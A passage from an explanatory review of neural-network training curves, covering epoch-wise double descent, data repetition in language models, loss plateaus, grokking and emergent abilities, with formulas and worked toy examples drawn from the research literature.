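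Stephenson and Lee also ran two removal tests. In one, they broke the training photographs down into principal components, the directions in which the photographs vary most, and discarded the smaller ones. With only the 100 largest components, which hold 90% of the variance, the peak disappeared. They give the label noise in this experiment as 10% in the text and 20% in the figure's caption, and the appendix doesn't resolve the difference. Test error also got worse, as expected if the discarded components were useful. But besides removing slow features, this treatment blurs the training photographs while leaving the test photographs sharp, and it removes the low-variance directions along which a regression would fit noise.

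In the other test, Stephenson and Lee trained the network normally for some number of epochs, then replaced the weights of its last layer with an exact solution to a simplified version of the problem. If the peak comes from the order in which the network learns, skipping to the end of the last layer's training should remove it. The replacement removed the peak at every noise level from 0 to 40%, and test error was as good as before or better. They regard this as a counterexample to the complexity hypothesis, because the procedure can fit the whole training set without producing a peak. This test is their best evidence that timing matters, although using the exact solution changes the loss function as well as the timing.

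Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, found that adding a second layer to a linear model changes which features it learns slowly. In a one-layer model, the speed of learning along a direction depends on how much the inputs vary along it. With two layers, it also depends on how strongly that direction is related to the correct output, so a network can quickly learn a direction with little variation if it is useful enough. Removing the smallest principal components is therefore only a rough way to remove a deep network's slow features. Olmin and Lindsten also found a way for double descent to occur that the one-layer model doesn't have, and deeper networks may have further causes that neither model includes.

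### Language models and repeated data

The clearest related effect in language models comes from repeating part of the training data. In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small fraction of the training text and found that test loss was worst at an intermediate amount of repetition. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) calls this double descent, although the horizontal axis is the amount of repetition rather than model size or training time.

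Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with up-to-date methods. They trained transformers with 34 million to 344 million parameters. In every run with repetition, 90% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) came from documents that appeared once, and 10% came from a smaller pool of documents that appeared many times. They varied only the size of this pool, so documents in a smaller pool appeared more often.

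Test loss peaked in between, at 1.0 to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. The smallest model did worst with about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times, and the largest with about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. Without repetition, the largest model could have matched its worst result with about two-thirds of the computing power. That estimate relies on a curve fitted to only six training runs, so it is less certain than the existence of the peak.

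Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in a linear regression. The regression sees only some of the inputs that determine the answer, and the hidden ones act as noise. Its training set has a group of unique examples and a group that appears $r$ times. The expected test error is

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\left((C_u+rC_d)^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)(C_u+rC_d)^{-1}\right)\right]$$

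where $\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is the strength of the hidden inputs. $C_u$ and $C_d$ are tables of how the visible inputs vary together in the unique and the repeated examples, and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal of a table. With $r=1$, the trace is the noise error of ordinary regression again. The new part is $r^2$. Noise in different examples partly cancels out, but copies of one example all carry the same noise, so it accumulates.

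A large pool repeated a few times is nearly as good as fresh data. A tiny pool repeated thousands of times does little harm, because memorizing it takes up only a small part of the model's capacity. The damage is greatest when the pool is heavily weighted and large enough that memorizing it would take up much of that capacity. In the simulations, the most harmful pool size was larger for regressions with more visible inputs, just as it was for larger language models.

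The regression therefore matches the peak's shape and the direction in which it moves. This supports Chudnovsky and colleagues' modest conclusion that such a peak can arise without anything peculiar to transformers, but it doesn't establish that the language models' peak arises this way. Hernandez and colleagues had linked the damage to induction heads, the parts of a transformer that copy from earlier text, and a regression has none. The two explanations could be compatible if memorizing the pool takes capacity away from induction heads in particular. Jermyn saw something like this in Henighan and colleagues' toy model, where each heavily repeated example displaced one of the five features the network would otherwise have stored.

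Repeating the whole training set gives a different pattern. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh data. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), the penalty for repetition grows faster than linearly with both the number of repetitions and the model's size relative to its unique data. In that paper's formula, the penalty keeps growing and has no peak.

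Scaling studies of ordinary language models generally don't show double descent in model size. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that a scaling study of vision transformers doesn't either, and suggest that regularization, including early stopping, may be the reason. The ratio of data to parameters probably matters too. A common recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, so larger models also get more data, and the number of parameters never reaches the number of tokens. That could change if models keep growing while the supply of good text doesn't.

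## Loss plateaus and grokking: waiting for different reasons

A loss plateau is even easier to produce than a double descent peak, because anything that delays learning produces one. The length of the delay is more informative than the shape of the curve. Two models can have nearly identical loss curves and still respond very differently when researchers change the starting weights or the learning rate.

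### A saddle and a bottleneck

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, worked out how long the plateau lasts in a deep linear network. The smallest version of their network has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies the input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, and the correct answer is $s$ times the input. Gradient descent with small steps gives

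$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a(s-ab)$$

where $\tau$ is one divided by the learning rate. Each weight learns at a speed proportional to the other weight, so if both start near zero, both learn slowly. At exactly zero neither moves at all, even though the loss is high. Mathematicians call such a point a saddle, because the loss falls in some directions away from it and rises in others, like the ground around a mountain pass.

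If the two weights start equal, their product $u = ab$ follows $\tau\,du/dt = 2u(s-u)$. The time it takes to grow from $u_0$ to half its final value is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\frac{s-u_0}{u_0}$$

Suppose $s$ is 1 and both weights start at 0.01, so the product starts at 0.0001. The wait is then about 4.6$\tau$. Halfway through it, the product has grown a hundredfold, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. Starting weights 100 times smaller make the initial product 10,000 times smaller, which adds another 4.6$\tau/s$ to the wait. The wait therefore grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink.

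A network with many inputs and outputs has a separate $s$ for each component of the task. A component half as strong takes about twice as long to learn, so the loss can fall in steps. A single-layer network has no plateau because its weight learns fastest at the start. Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with a nonlinear activation function on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 features. Its components followed nearly the same S-shaped curves as the formula, though the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

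A second simple equation also gives a long wait and a sudden change:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r + x^2$$

When $r$ is negative, there are two values of $x$ at which nothing changes. As $r$ rises these two equilibria move together, and they meet at zero and vanish once $r$ is positive. If $r$ is only slightly positive, $x$ still slows to a crawl where they used to be. This leftover slow region is known as a ghost. The time $x$ takes to pass all the way through is

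$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{r+x^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{r}}$$

With $r = 0.01$ the passage takes 31.4 units of time, and cutting $r$ to a quarter of that value doubles the time to 62.8. The starting point hardly matters, because $x$ moves very fast when it is far from zero. When $r$ is 0.01, starting at $-1{,}000$ instead of $-10$ adds only 0.1 units.

If a network's loss stayed high until $x$ got through, its curve would look much like the linear network's, but a few runs with different starting values would be enough to tell the two networks apart.

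### Ghosts in recurrent networks

*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) applied the second equation to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one moment at a time and carry their activity from each moment to the next. In the paper's simplest task, the network must keep its output at 0 for a delay $T$ and then switch it to 1. In the one-variable model of this task, $x$ starts at zero and the output switches on when $x$ shoots upwards, after a time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. This is half the time of the full passage, because $x$ starts in the middle. Training adjusts $r$ until the output switches at time $T$.

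So $x$ describes the network's activity within a single trial, and its slow passage is not the plateau in the training curve. That plateau has another source. If $r$ is too large, the output switches on too early, and the loss is $T - \pi/(2\sqrt{r})$. For large $r$ this is close to $T$ and nearly flat, with a slope of only $\pi/(4r^{3/2})$. Adding up the steps, gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ needs about

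$$\frac{8}{5\pi\alpha}\left(r_0^{5/2} - r_*^{5/2}\right)$$

of them to bring $r$ from its starting value $r_0$ down to the correct value $r_*$. Dinc and colleagues ran a case with a delay of 100, a learning rate of $10^{-10}$ and $r$ starting ten times too high. The formula gives about 1,500 steps, and their loss dropped abruptly at around step 1,500. Doubling $r_0$ would make the wait about 5.7 times as long. The training plateau therefore follows neither the logarithm of the linear network nor the $\pi/\sqrt{r}$ of the ghost itself.

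The model also predicts a learning rate above which training fails permanently. If one step takes $r$ below a quarter of its correct value, the output never switches on during the trial. The loss is then flat, so there is no gradient to bring $r$ back. The critical rate is $3\pi^4/(32T^5)$, or about $9\times10^{-10}$ for a delay of 100. Learning in the simulations stopped at that rate.

That result only checks the algebra of the toy model, but Dinc and colleagues found the same behaviour in recurrent networks with 100 neurons. A ghost formed as the loss dropped, and a high learning rate left the network stuck with almost no gradient. Making the output less confident let stuck networks learn again. This intervention is fairly specific, because the flat loss in the toy model comes from a confidently wrong output.

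Ghosts don't explain every drop in these networks, and two similar drops can have different causes even within one training run. In one task, the network had to remember which of two cues it had received and respond after a delay. The loss of a network with restricted connections dropped sharply twice. At the first drop, the network acquired two stable states, one for each response. At the second, it formed ghosts that delayed the response. In a network with unrestricted connections, the early sharp drops came with new equilibria, and a ghost appeared only later.

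### Units that have not yet specialized

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network, each with three hidden units. At first, every student unit learns the same blend of all three teacher units, and the error stays at about 0.0203. Because the student units are nearly identical, gradient descent changes them in almost the same way. Their tiny random differences grow until each unit specializes in one teacher unit, and then the error falls to zero.

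This is also a saddle, so the differences between units grow exponentially, and making them 100 times smaller at the start again adds 4.6 time constants. But the student plateaus because its units are alike, not because its weights are small, as in the linear network. A linear network can have a plateau with only one hidden unit, whereas Saad and Solla's formula gives a plateau error of zero for a student with one unit, because there is no other unit for it to separate from. Researchers could test this in a larger network by starting the units further apart without increasing the average size of their weights, and seeing whether the plateau gets shorter.

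Inoue, Park and Okada ran a less specific removal test in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*. They used natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step for how strongly the parameters affect the network's output, and found no plateau at low learning rates. This is good evidence that the geometry around the saddle causes the delay in these networks. But natural gradient descent should also shorten the delay in the linear network, so this test can't distinguish the two saddles.

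### Progress that the loss doesn't register

A network can also seem to be searching at random. In a sparse parity task, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of $k$ secret bits are ones. If 3 of 50 bits are secret, there are 19,600 possible sets of secret bits. Knowing two of the three doesn't help predict the answer. Barak and colleagues found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) that several kinds of neural network learn such tasks abruptly, after a number of steps that grows roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$.

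A blind search through the possible sets would take a similar number of steps, so the length of the wait fits both explanations. Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the networks don't search blindly, because the gradient is slightly biased towards the correct bits from early on and training amplifies this bias. None of this progress shows up in the loss or the error rate. Measuring the weights can separate the two explanations, because amplification leaves a growing trace in the weights on the secret bits, whereas a blind search is no closer to succeeding after 10,000 failed attempts than it was at the start.

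Hidden progress during a plateau rules out blind search, but few other explanations. The linear network's weights and the differences between Saad and Solla's units also grow steadily while the loss hardly changes. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case in Pythia-160m, a small language model learning facts from invented biographies. During the plateau, the model had already finished learning from the words of the sentence templates but had barely begun to learn from the people's names, so it gave very similar answers to questions with the same template. To explain a plateau, researchers have to identify the part that is still missing and show that supplying it ends the plateau.

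### Attention as the slow step in transformers

In transformers, most of the recent experiments point to attention. At each position in a text, an attention head takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions, and these weights form its attention pattern. Before training, the pattern is roughly uniform, so if only one position out of hundreds matters, it contributes very little to the prediction.

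Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, built a toy model of this situation. The input is a sequence of $T$ vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and the answer depends only on the last vector. The model has to learn where to look and what to do with what it finds there. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+\Delta a}{\sqrt{d}\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w}{\sqrt{d}\,T}$$

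where $w$ measures how well the model has learned what to do with the vector, and $\Delta a$ is the extra attention score of the last position. At first $w$ is zero, so looking at the right position would not improve the answer and attention receives no training signal. Once $w$ has grown a little, each quantity speeds up the other. The same feedback operates between the two weights of the linear network, but there is a difference at the starting point. Weights of exactly zero would keep the linear network on its saddle forever, while here $w$ begins to grow at once.

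The equations imply a wait roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T$, and simulations of the toy model match this almost perfectly. In a standard two-layer transformer trained on a version of the task, the wait changed in the predicted directions but with different exponents. Doubling $d$ lengthened the wait by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.4 in the toy model. Repeating the relevant vector four times in the sequence should cut the wait to a quarter, but the law fitted to the transformer gives about a third. Zucchet and colleagues found that the optimizer, the architecture and the details of the task all affect these exponents. The toy model seems to contain the right causes, but it can't yet predict the wait for a given transformer.

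Gopalani and Hu (2025) changed attention directly in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. They trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the sums of neighbouring pairs modulo 17. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably. When they multiplied attention at those positions by 10 from the start, the network learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer.

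Giving a network part of the answer could speed up learning under almost any explanation, so it matters more which parts remove the plateau. Gopalani and Hu took components from a trained network, froze them and retrained the rest. There was no significant plateau when they supplied the trained attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that stand for each number and position). The plateau remained when they supplied the trained embeddings and output layer but left attention untrained at the start. It also remained when they supplied the trained feedforward layer, which processes each position separately.

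Gopalani and Hu's transformer also had no softmax in its attention. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) attributes a plateau in learning to reason partly to softmax saturation and gradient starvation, in which easily learned patterns use up most of the training signal. Its experiments with suppressing syntax support the idea that learning sentence structure competes with learning to reason. Softmax saturation may contribute to that plateau, but Gopalani and Hu's result means that transformers can have plateaus without it.

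Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether attention also explains changes in plateau length. Their transformer had to predict rows of coloured cells, in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing attention towards the three relevant cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps at every row length, although the network still had to infer which of 256 update rules applied. Removing both the plateau and its dependence on row length is stronger evidence for the attention explanation than shortening the plateau at one length would be.

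Baherwani and colleagues then studied several abilities in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, including continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. They took the first saved version of a model that had this ability and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. Some of the heads attended to the previous word and others copied an earlier continuation, which together make up an induction head.

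This is one of the few experiments to intervene on a suspected cause inside a real language model. The result is limited because most of the saved versions were 1,000 training steps apart. Attention was the last missing piece just before the jump, but something else could have held the model back earlier. Gopalani and Hu also looked at Pythia and found that its internal representations of different words became nearly parallel early in training, as in their small network. That matches a symptom of the plateau, but they didn't test its cause in Pythia.

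### Seven explanations for one plateau

Researchers seldom test several explanations on the same plateau. Sahasrabudhe (2026) did so in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, using a task in which each prompt has $K$ possible answers and a short code identifies the correct one. A small transformer first learned the possible answers for each prompt without using the code. Its loss then stayed at $\ln K$, the cross-entropy of assigning equal probability to $K$ answers (about 3.0 for $K = 20$). Thousands of steps later, the network started using the code and the loss fell to nearly zero.

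The number of possible answers per prompt determined the height of the plateau but did not affect its length. With 10,000 examples in total, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether each prompt had 5 answers or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps.

Changing the learning rate was the most useful test for comparing toy models. For small learning rates, both Saxe and colleagues' formula and Saad and Solla's make the wait inversely proportional to the rate. But when Sahasrabudhe raised the rate from 0.0003 to 0.002, the wait grew from 2,100 steps to 7,550. Measurements of the loss around the network's position confirmed that it was at a saddle, with one very shallow downhill direction. Sahasrabudhe suggests that random noise in the gradient, which increases with the learning rate, keeps pushing the network away from that direction. So a network can be escaping from a saddle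 even when the simplest theories of such escapes predict the opposite effect of the learning rate. A two-layer linear network never left the plateau, because it can't combine the prompt with the code.

These results need repeating, since most come from a single random seed, and where Sahasrabudhe tried three seeds, the wait typically varied by about 30% between them. The transformer also used a different optimizer from the plain gradient descent in the formulas. The paper's appendix lists six of the seven proposed explanations as falsified and one as inconclusive. One of the six is about label noise, but adding noise also makes the task harder, so that test can't isolate the effect of noise. Some of the seven, such as the idea that $K$ determines the length of the wait, are closer to single predictions than to full mechanisms.

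### Grokking by circuit and by threshold

In the plateaus above, the training loss itself stops falling for a while, whereas in grokking only the improvement on new examples is delayed. Baherwani and colleagues therefore treat the two as distinct phenomena.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 gets its answers. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles with the identity

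$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

The score for each possible answer $c$ is then proportional to $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. The network does this for a handful of frequencies $\omega$ and adds up the scores.

Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, so they could follow this circuit through training. They removed the key frequencies from the network's output and measured how much worse it did on the training set. This would barely affect a network that had only memorized its examples. They also kept only those frequencies and measured the loss again. Both measures began to change long before test accuracy rose, so the circuit was forming while the network still relied on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removed the memorized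 part.

In the same year, Noam Levi and colleagues obtained the same kind of delayed curve from linear regression, which can't build a trigonometric circuit. They counted a prediction as accurate if its error was below a fixed threshold. A simplified case shows how the delay arises. Suppose new examples vary equally along two directions, but the training examples happen to vary very little along the second, with eigenvalues of 1 and 0.001. If the weight error along each direction starts at 1, then after time $t$

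$$\text{test loss} = e^{-2t} + e^{-0.002t}, \qquad \text{training loss} = e^{-2t} + 0.001\,e^{-0.002t}$$

The slow direction contributes almost nothing to the training loss, because the training examples barely vary along it. We count a prediction as accurate if it is within 0.1 of the true answer, and assume the errors are normally distributed.

| Time | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test loss |
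|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 96% | 8% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 21% | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 54% | 0.018 |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% | 0.0025 |

Test accuracy reaches 95% about a thousand times later than training accuracy does. On the logarithmic time axis usual in plots of grokking, this looks like a long plateau and a sudden rise. But after the first few moments, the model's test loss falls by the same fraction in every unit of time, and nothing special happens to the model at time 3,000. If the tolerance were 1 instead of 0.1, test accuracy would reach 95% at about time 700.

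The test loss therefore distinguishes the two cases. In the linear model, it falls steadily throughout the delay, and changing the threshold changes when the model appears to learn. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the test loss stayed high and then dropped sharply, so the sudden change didn't depend on the threshold. Internal measurements also distinguish the cases, because the transformer contained a specific circuit. Levi and colleagues' result doesn't undermine Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the transformer, but it means that a delayed rise in accuracy is poor evidence that a network has switched from memorizing to understanding.

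### Weight size, new features and rounding errors

In 2022, Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark offered another explanation for the delay, based on the size of the weights. They argued that a network with large starting weights can fit its training data without finding a general solution. Weight decay then takes a long time, on their account, to shrink the weights to a size where general solutions are common. They produced grokking in networks trained on handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights. In arithmetic tasks, holding the weights at a small fixed size nearly eliminated the delay.

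Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the network first fits the data using its initial features, which researchers call lazy training, and learns better features only later. By rescaling the network's output, they could control how quickly it learned new features, and therefore how long grokking was delayed. Their networks grokked without weight decay, so the slow shrinking of weights can't be the only cause of grokking. Liu and colleagues' intervention also fits this account, because larger starting weights make training lazier, so it is a poor way to choose between the two explanations.

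Many networks without weight decay or other regularization never grok, and Lucas Prieto and colleagues (2025) traced this to rounding. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any answers. Eventually the gap between the logits for an example is so large that the computer rounds away the smaller terms in the softmax sum. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, $1 + e^{-17}$ is stored as exactly 1. The loss on that example is then exactly zero, and learning stops.

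Two interventions supported this account. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that avoids the rounding problem, and networks grokked without regularization. They also removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, and the networks generalized quickly. This suggests that weight decay helps partly by keeping the numbers in a workable range. Rounding errors explain why some networks never generalize, but avoiding them doesn't by itself produce a trigonometric circuit, so this account is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' account.

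The cause that limits learning may also differ between tasks. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports interventions on modular arithmetic and two language-like tasks, Dyck and SCAN. Suppressing the proposed cause, a feature of the training geometry, delayed or prevented grokking in all three. Boosting it had no effect on modular arithmetic but made grokking 40 to 50% faster on Dyck. On SCAN, a mild boost produced grokking at about 8,500 steps, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in untreated runs, while a strong boost prevented it within the training budget. The proposed cause seems necessary for grokking in all three tasks, but boosting it speeds up grokking only in some.

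### One cause for several curves

In 2023, Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger argued in the opposite direction, that curves with different names can have the same cause. They proposed that grokking and double descent both arise because networks learn some patterns faster than others. In their account, a network first learns quick patterns that generalize, then patterns that fit only the training set, and finally slow patterns that generalize well. They also extended the idea from training time to model size, and produced a version of grokking in which test accuracy rises late as the model grows.

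Finding that new effect counts in the theory's favour. But "good patterns, then bad ones, then good ones" nearly restates that test error falls, rises and falls again. The theory needs a way to identify the patterns and measure their speeds before anyone sees the curve. It also has trouble with linear regression, where the double descent peak appears even if a computer solves for the weights in one step. That calculation involves no gradual learning, so learning speed can't cause the peak there.

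Yufei Huang and colleagues proposed more specifically in 2024 that circuits that memorize compete with circuits that generalize. They built on work by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, who had predicted that a network that had grokked would lose its ability to generalize if it trained further on a small enough data set, and then observed this. Huang and colleagues varied model size and the amount of data in small transformers learning arithmetic, and confirmed two predictions about when double descent would occur. When they added a second task that required pure memorization, only the larger models generalized on the arithmetic, which resembles an emergent ability.

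Changing a few settings in one kind of network produced all three curves as the theory predicted. This supports a shared mechanism, not just a common description, within those small transformers. It doesn't establish a shared mechanism for Levi and colleagues' linear model, which has no competing circuits, or for language models whose abilities appear when they learn an attention pattern.

Linear models offer a more concrete connection between grokking and double descent. The thin directions that cause the peak in test error also cause the late rise in test accuracy, and both effects are greatest when the number of examples is close to the number of inputs. But the delay in accuracy, unlike the peak, occurs even when the model can capture everything in the labels. The same difference appears in neural networks. Stephenson and Lee's ResNets showed a clear second descent during training only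 with enough label noise, whereas the arithmetic networks grok with every label correct.

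## Emergent abilities: measurement, skills and chance

Emergent abilities appear only in larger models, so researchers plot them against model size or training compute instead of time. Again, several causes can produce the same curve. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples in 2022 and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

One example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model failed. Its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

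Even in these examples, size wasn't the only factor. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored close to chance, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues also looked at the cross-entropy loss on six tasks where scores jumped suddenly. The loss improved with size even among small models that scored near chance, so the scores didn't reflect some of the progress. But they regarded scoring as an incomplete explanation at best, and wrote that there were few compelling explanations for emergence.

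### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$. The probability $p$ of getting one token right then rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has $L$ tokens, errors are independent, and the grader gives credit only when every token is right, then

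$$\text{accuracy} = p^L = \exp\left(-L\,(N/c)^{-\alpha}\right)$$

where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. For answers of ten tokens, this gives the following.

| Probability per token | Accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Between the last two rows, accuracy rises by 55 percentage points, although the model gets less than one more token right per answer. Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.50 probability of getting each token right has a 91% chance of answering every question wrong on a 100-question test.

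Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and rescored them by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. The sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger test set, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original metric. This removal test is unusually specific because it changes only the scoring. However, they had only four model sizes, with a gap from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, so a jump inside that gap could look smooth.

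They also found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts. This is stronger evidence because the formula depends on how errors are spread across answers. A model that gets 90% of tokens right has an accuracy of zero if it makes exactly one mistake in every ten-token answer, but 0.90 if it gets 90% of answers entirely right and the rest entirely wrong.

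Other companies' models were harder to check, so Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the jumps that Jason Wei had labelled there appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grading. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often researchers used those metrics on tasks without jumps. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues switched the metric for Google's LaMDA models from multiple-choice grading to the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), and the jumps disappeared.

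Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress images and then reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff rose suddenly. This shows that scoring can produce a jump in a network that is improving smoothly, as the accuracy threshold does in the linear model of grokking, but not that scoring produced any particular jump in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may have real emergent abilities.

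### Jumps that survive a change of metric

On some tasks, the jump remains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots results on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, against pre-training loss (the loss on general text). The probability of the correct choice and the Brier score both improved only after the loss fell below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a new definition based on this result, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

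Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, rescored 56 models with a version of the Brier score. Performance still jumped on MMLU and on BIG-Bench's arithmetic questions, but it improved smoothly on a set of questions in Persian. The arithmetic result seems to contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, but Wu and Lo used multiple-choice questions, while Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 write out its answers. Whether arithmetic is "emergent" may depend on how researchers ask the question as well as how they score it.

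A continuous metric can also exaggerate a change. Suppose the natural logarithm of the probability of the right token rises from −10 to 0 in ten equal steps. The probability is still below 2% after six steps, and nearly all of its rise comes in the last four. A jump in the loss is therefore better evidence of an abrupt change in the model than a jump in the probability. The distortion is much smaller on questions with four options, where guessing already gives the right answer a probability of 25%.

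Some tasks have a threshold that no change of metric can remove. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample to the idea that every jump comes from how the task is scored, but we can't tell from it whether a shortage of layers explains any of the jumps in Wei and colleagues' collection.

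### Skills that work together or compete

Many tasks need several skills at once. In 2023 Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal proposed a theory in which each piece of text draws on a few random skills, and predicting the text well requires all of them. They assumed that larger models have lower loss, and so fail on fewer pieces of text. Because the skills are spread randomly over the text, only a limited share of skills can have high failure rates. When the loss above its floor falls by a factor of $k$, the theory's guarantee for combinations of $k$ skills becomes as good as its guarantee for single skills was before the fall.

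Needing several skills at once could make gradual improvement look like a jump. As a simplified example, suppose a task needs five skills that succeed independently. If each works half the time, the model completes the task 3% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, it completes the task 33% of the time, and at 95% it does so 77% of the time. The formula is the same as for ten-token answers, except that the exponent is the number of skills the task needs rather than the number of tokens the grader checks. Even the probability of a correct single-letter answer can stay low until all five skills are fairly reliable, so composition can explain jumps that remain when the metric changes.

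Maya Okawa and colleagues built a visual version in the same year. They trained small image generators on pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and size, and left some combinations out of the training set. The generators learned the individual attributes first. Success at drawing an unseen combination depended on the product of the success rates for its attributes, so it stayed low until the most slowly learned attribute improved, and then rose quickly. Because they tracked success over training time, their result is a closer model of a sudden change within one run than of a difference between model sizes.

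To test composition in a language model, researchers could measure each skill separately at every model size and check whether the product of those scores matches the score on the combined task, without fitting any parameters. Wei and colleagues suggested a similar experiment on an artificial task in 2022. The hard part is identifying the skills before seeing the curve, since anyone who picks them afterwards can probably find a set that fits.

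Skills can also compete for capacity in a model. In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) mixed modular addition with a task of pure memorization. A network trained on both tasks had to be about 1,570 times larger to generalize on addition than one trained on addition alone. Keeping the two tasks in separate parts of the parameters made the ability appear sooner, which supports the explanation that the tasks compete for capacity. A language model also has to memorize facts while it learns general rules, but nobody can remove all the facts from its training text to test whether its reasoning would appear at a smaller size.

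### A threshold in the data

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues used percolation theory from physics, which describes how scattered links suddenly join into one large cluster. In their model, the links connect entities to properties. A learner that has read that cats have fur, dogs have fur and dogs have tails can guess that cats have tails, because cats are linked to dogs by fur, and dogs are linked to tails. With few links, the entities form small, separate clusters, and the learner can't generalize from one cluster to another.

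Suppose there are $E$ entities and $K$ properties, and the learner has seen a random fraction $q$ of the possible pairs. An entity then has about $Kq$ known properties, each of which leads to about $Eq$ other entities. One step out to the properties and back therefore multiplies the number of connected entities by $EKq^2$. If this is below 1, the chain dies out. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing, so a giant cluster forms at

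$$q_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{EK}}$$

With 900 entities and 400 properties, the learner needs to see 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs, or 1 in 600. With four times as many properties, it needs to see 1,200 pairs. Above the threshold, the giant cluster includes a rapidly growing share of the entities, and the learner can generalize across all the entities in it.

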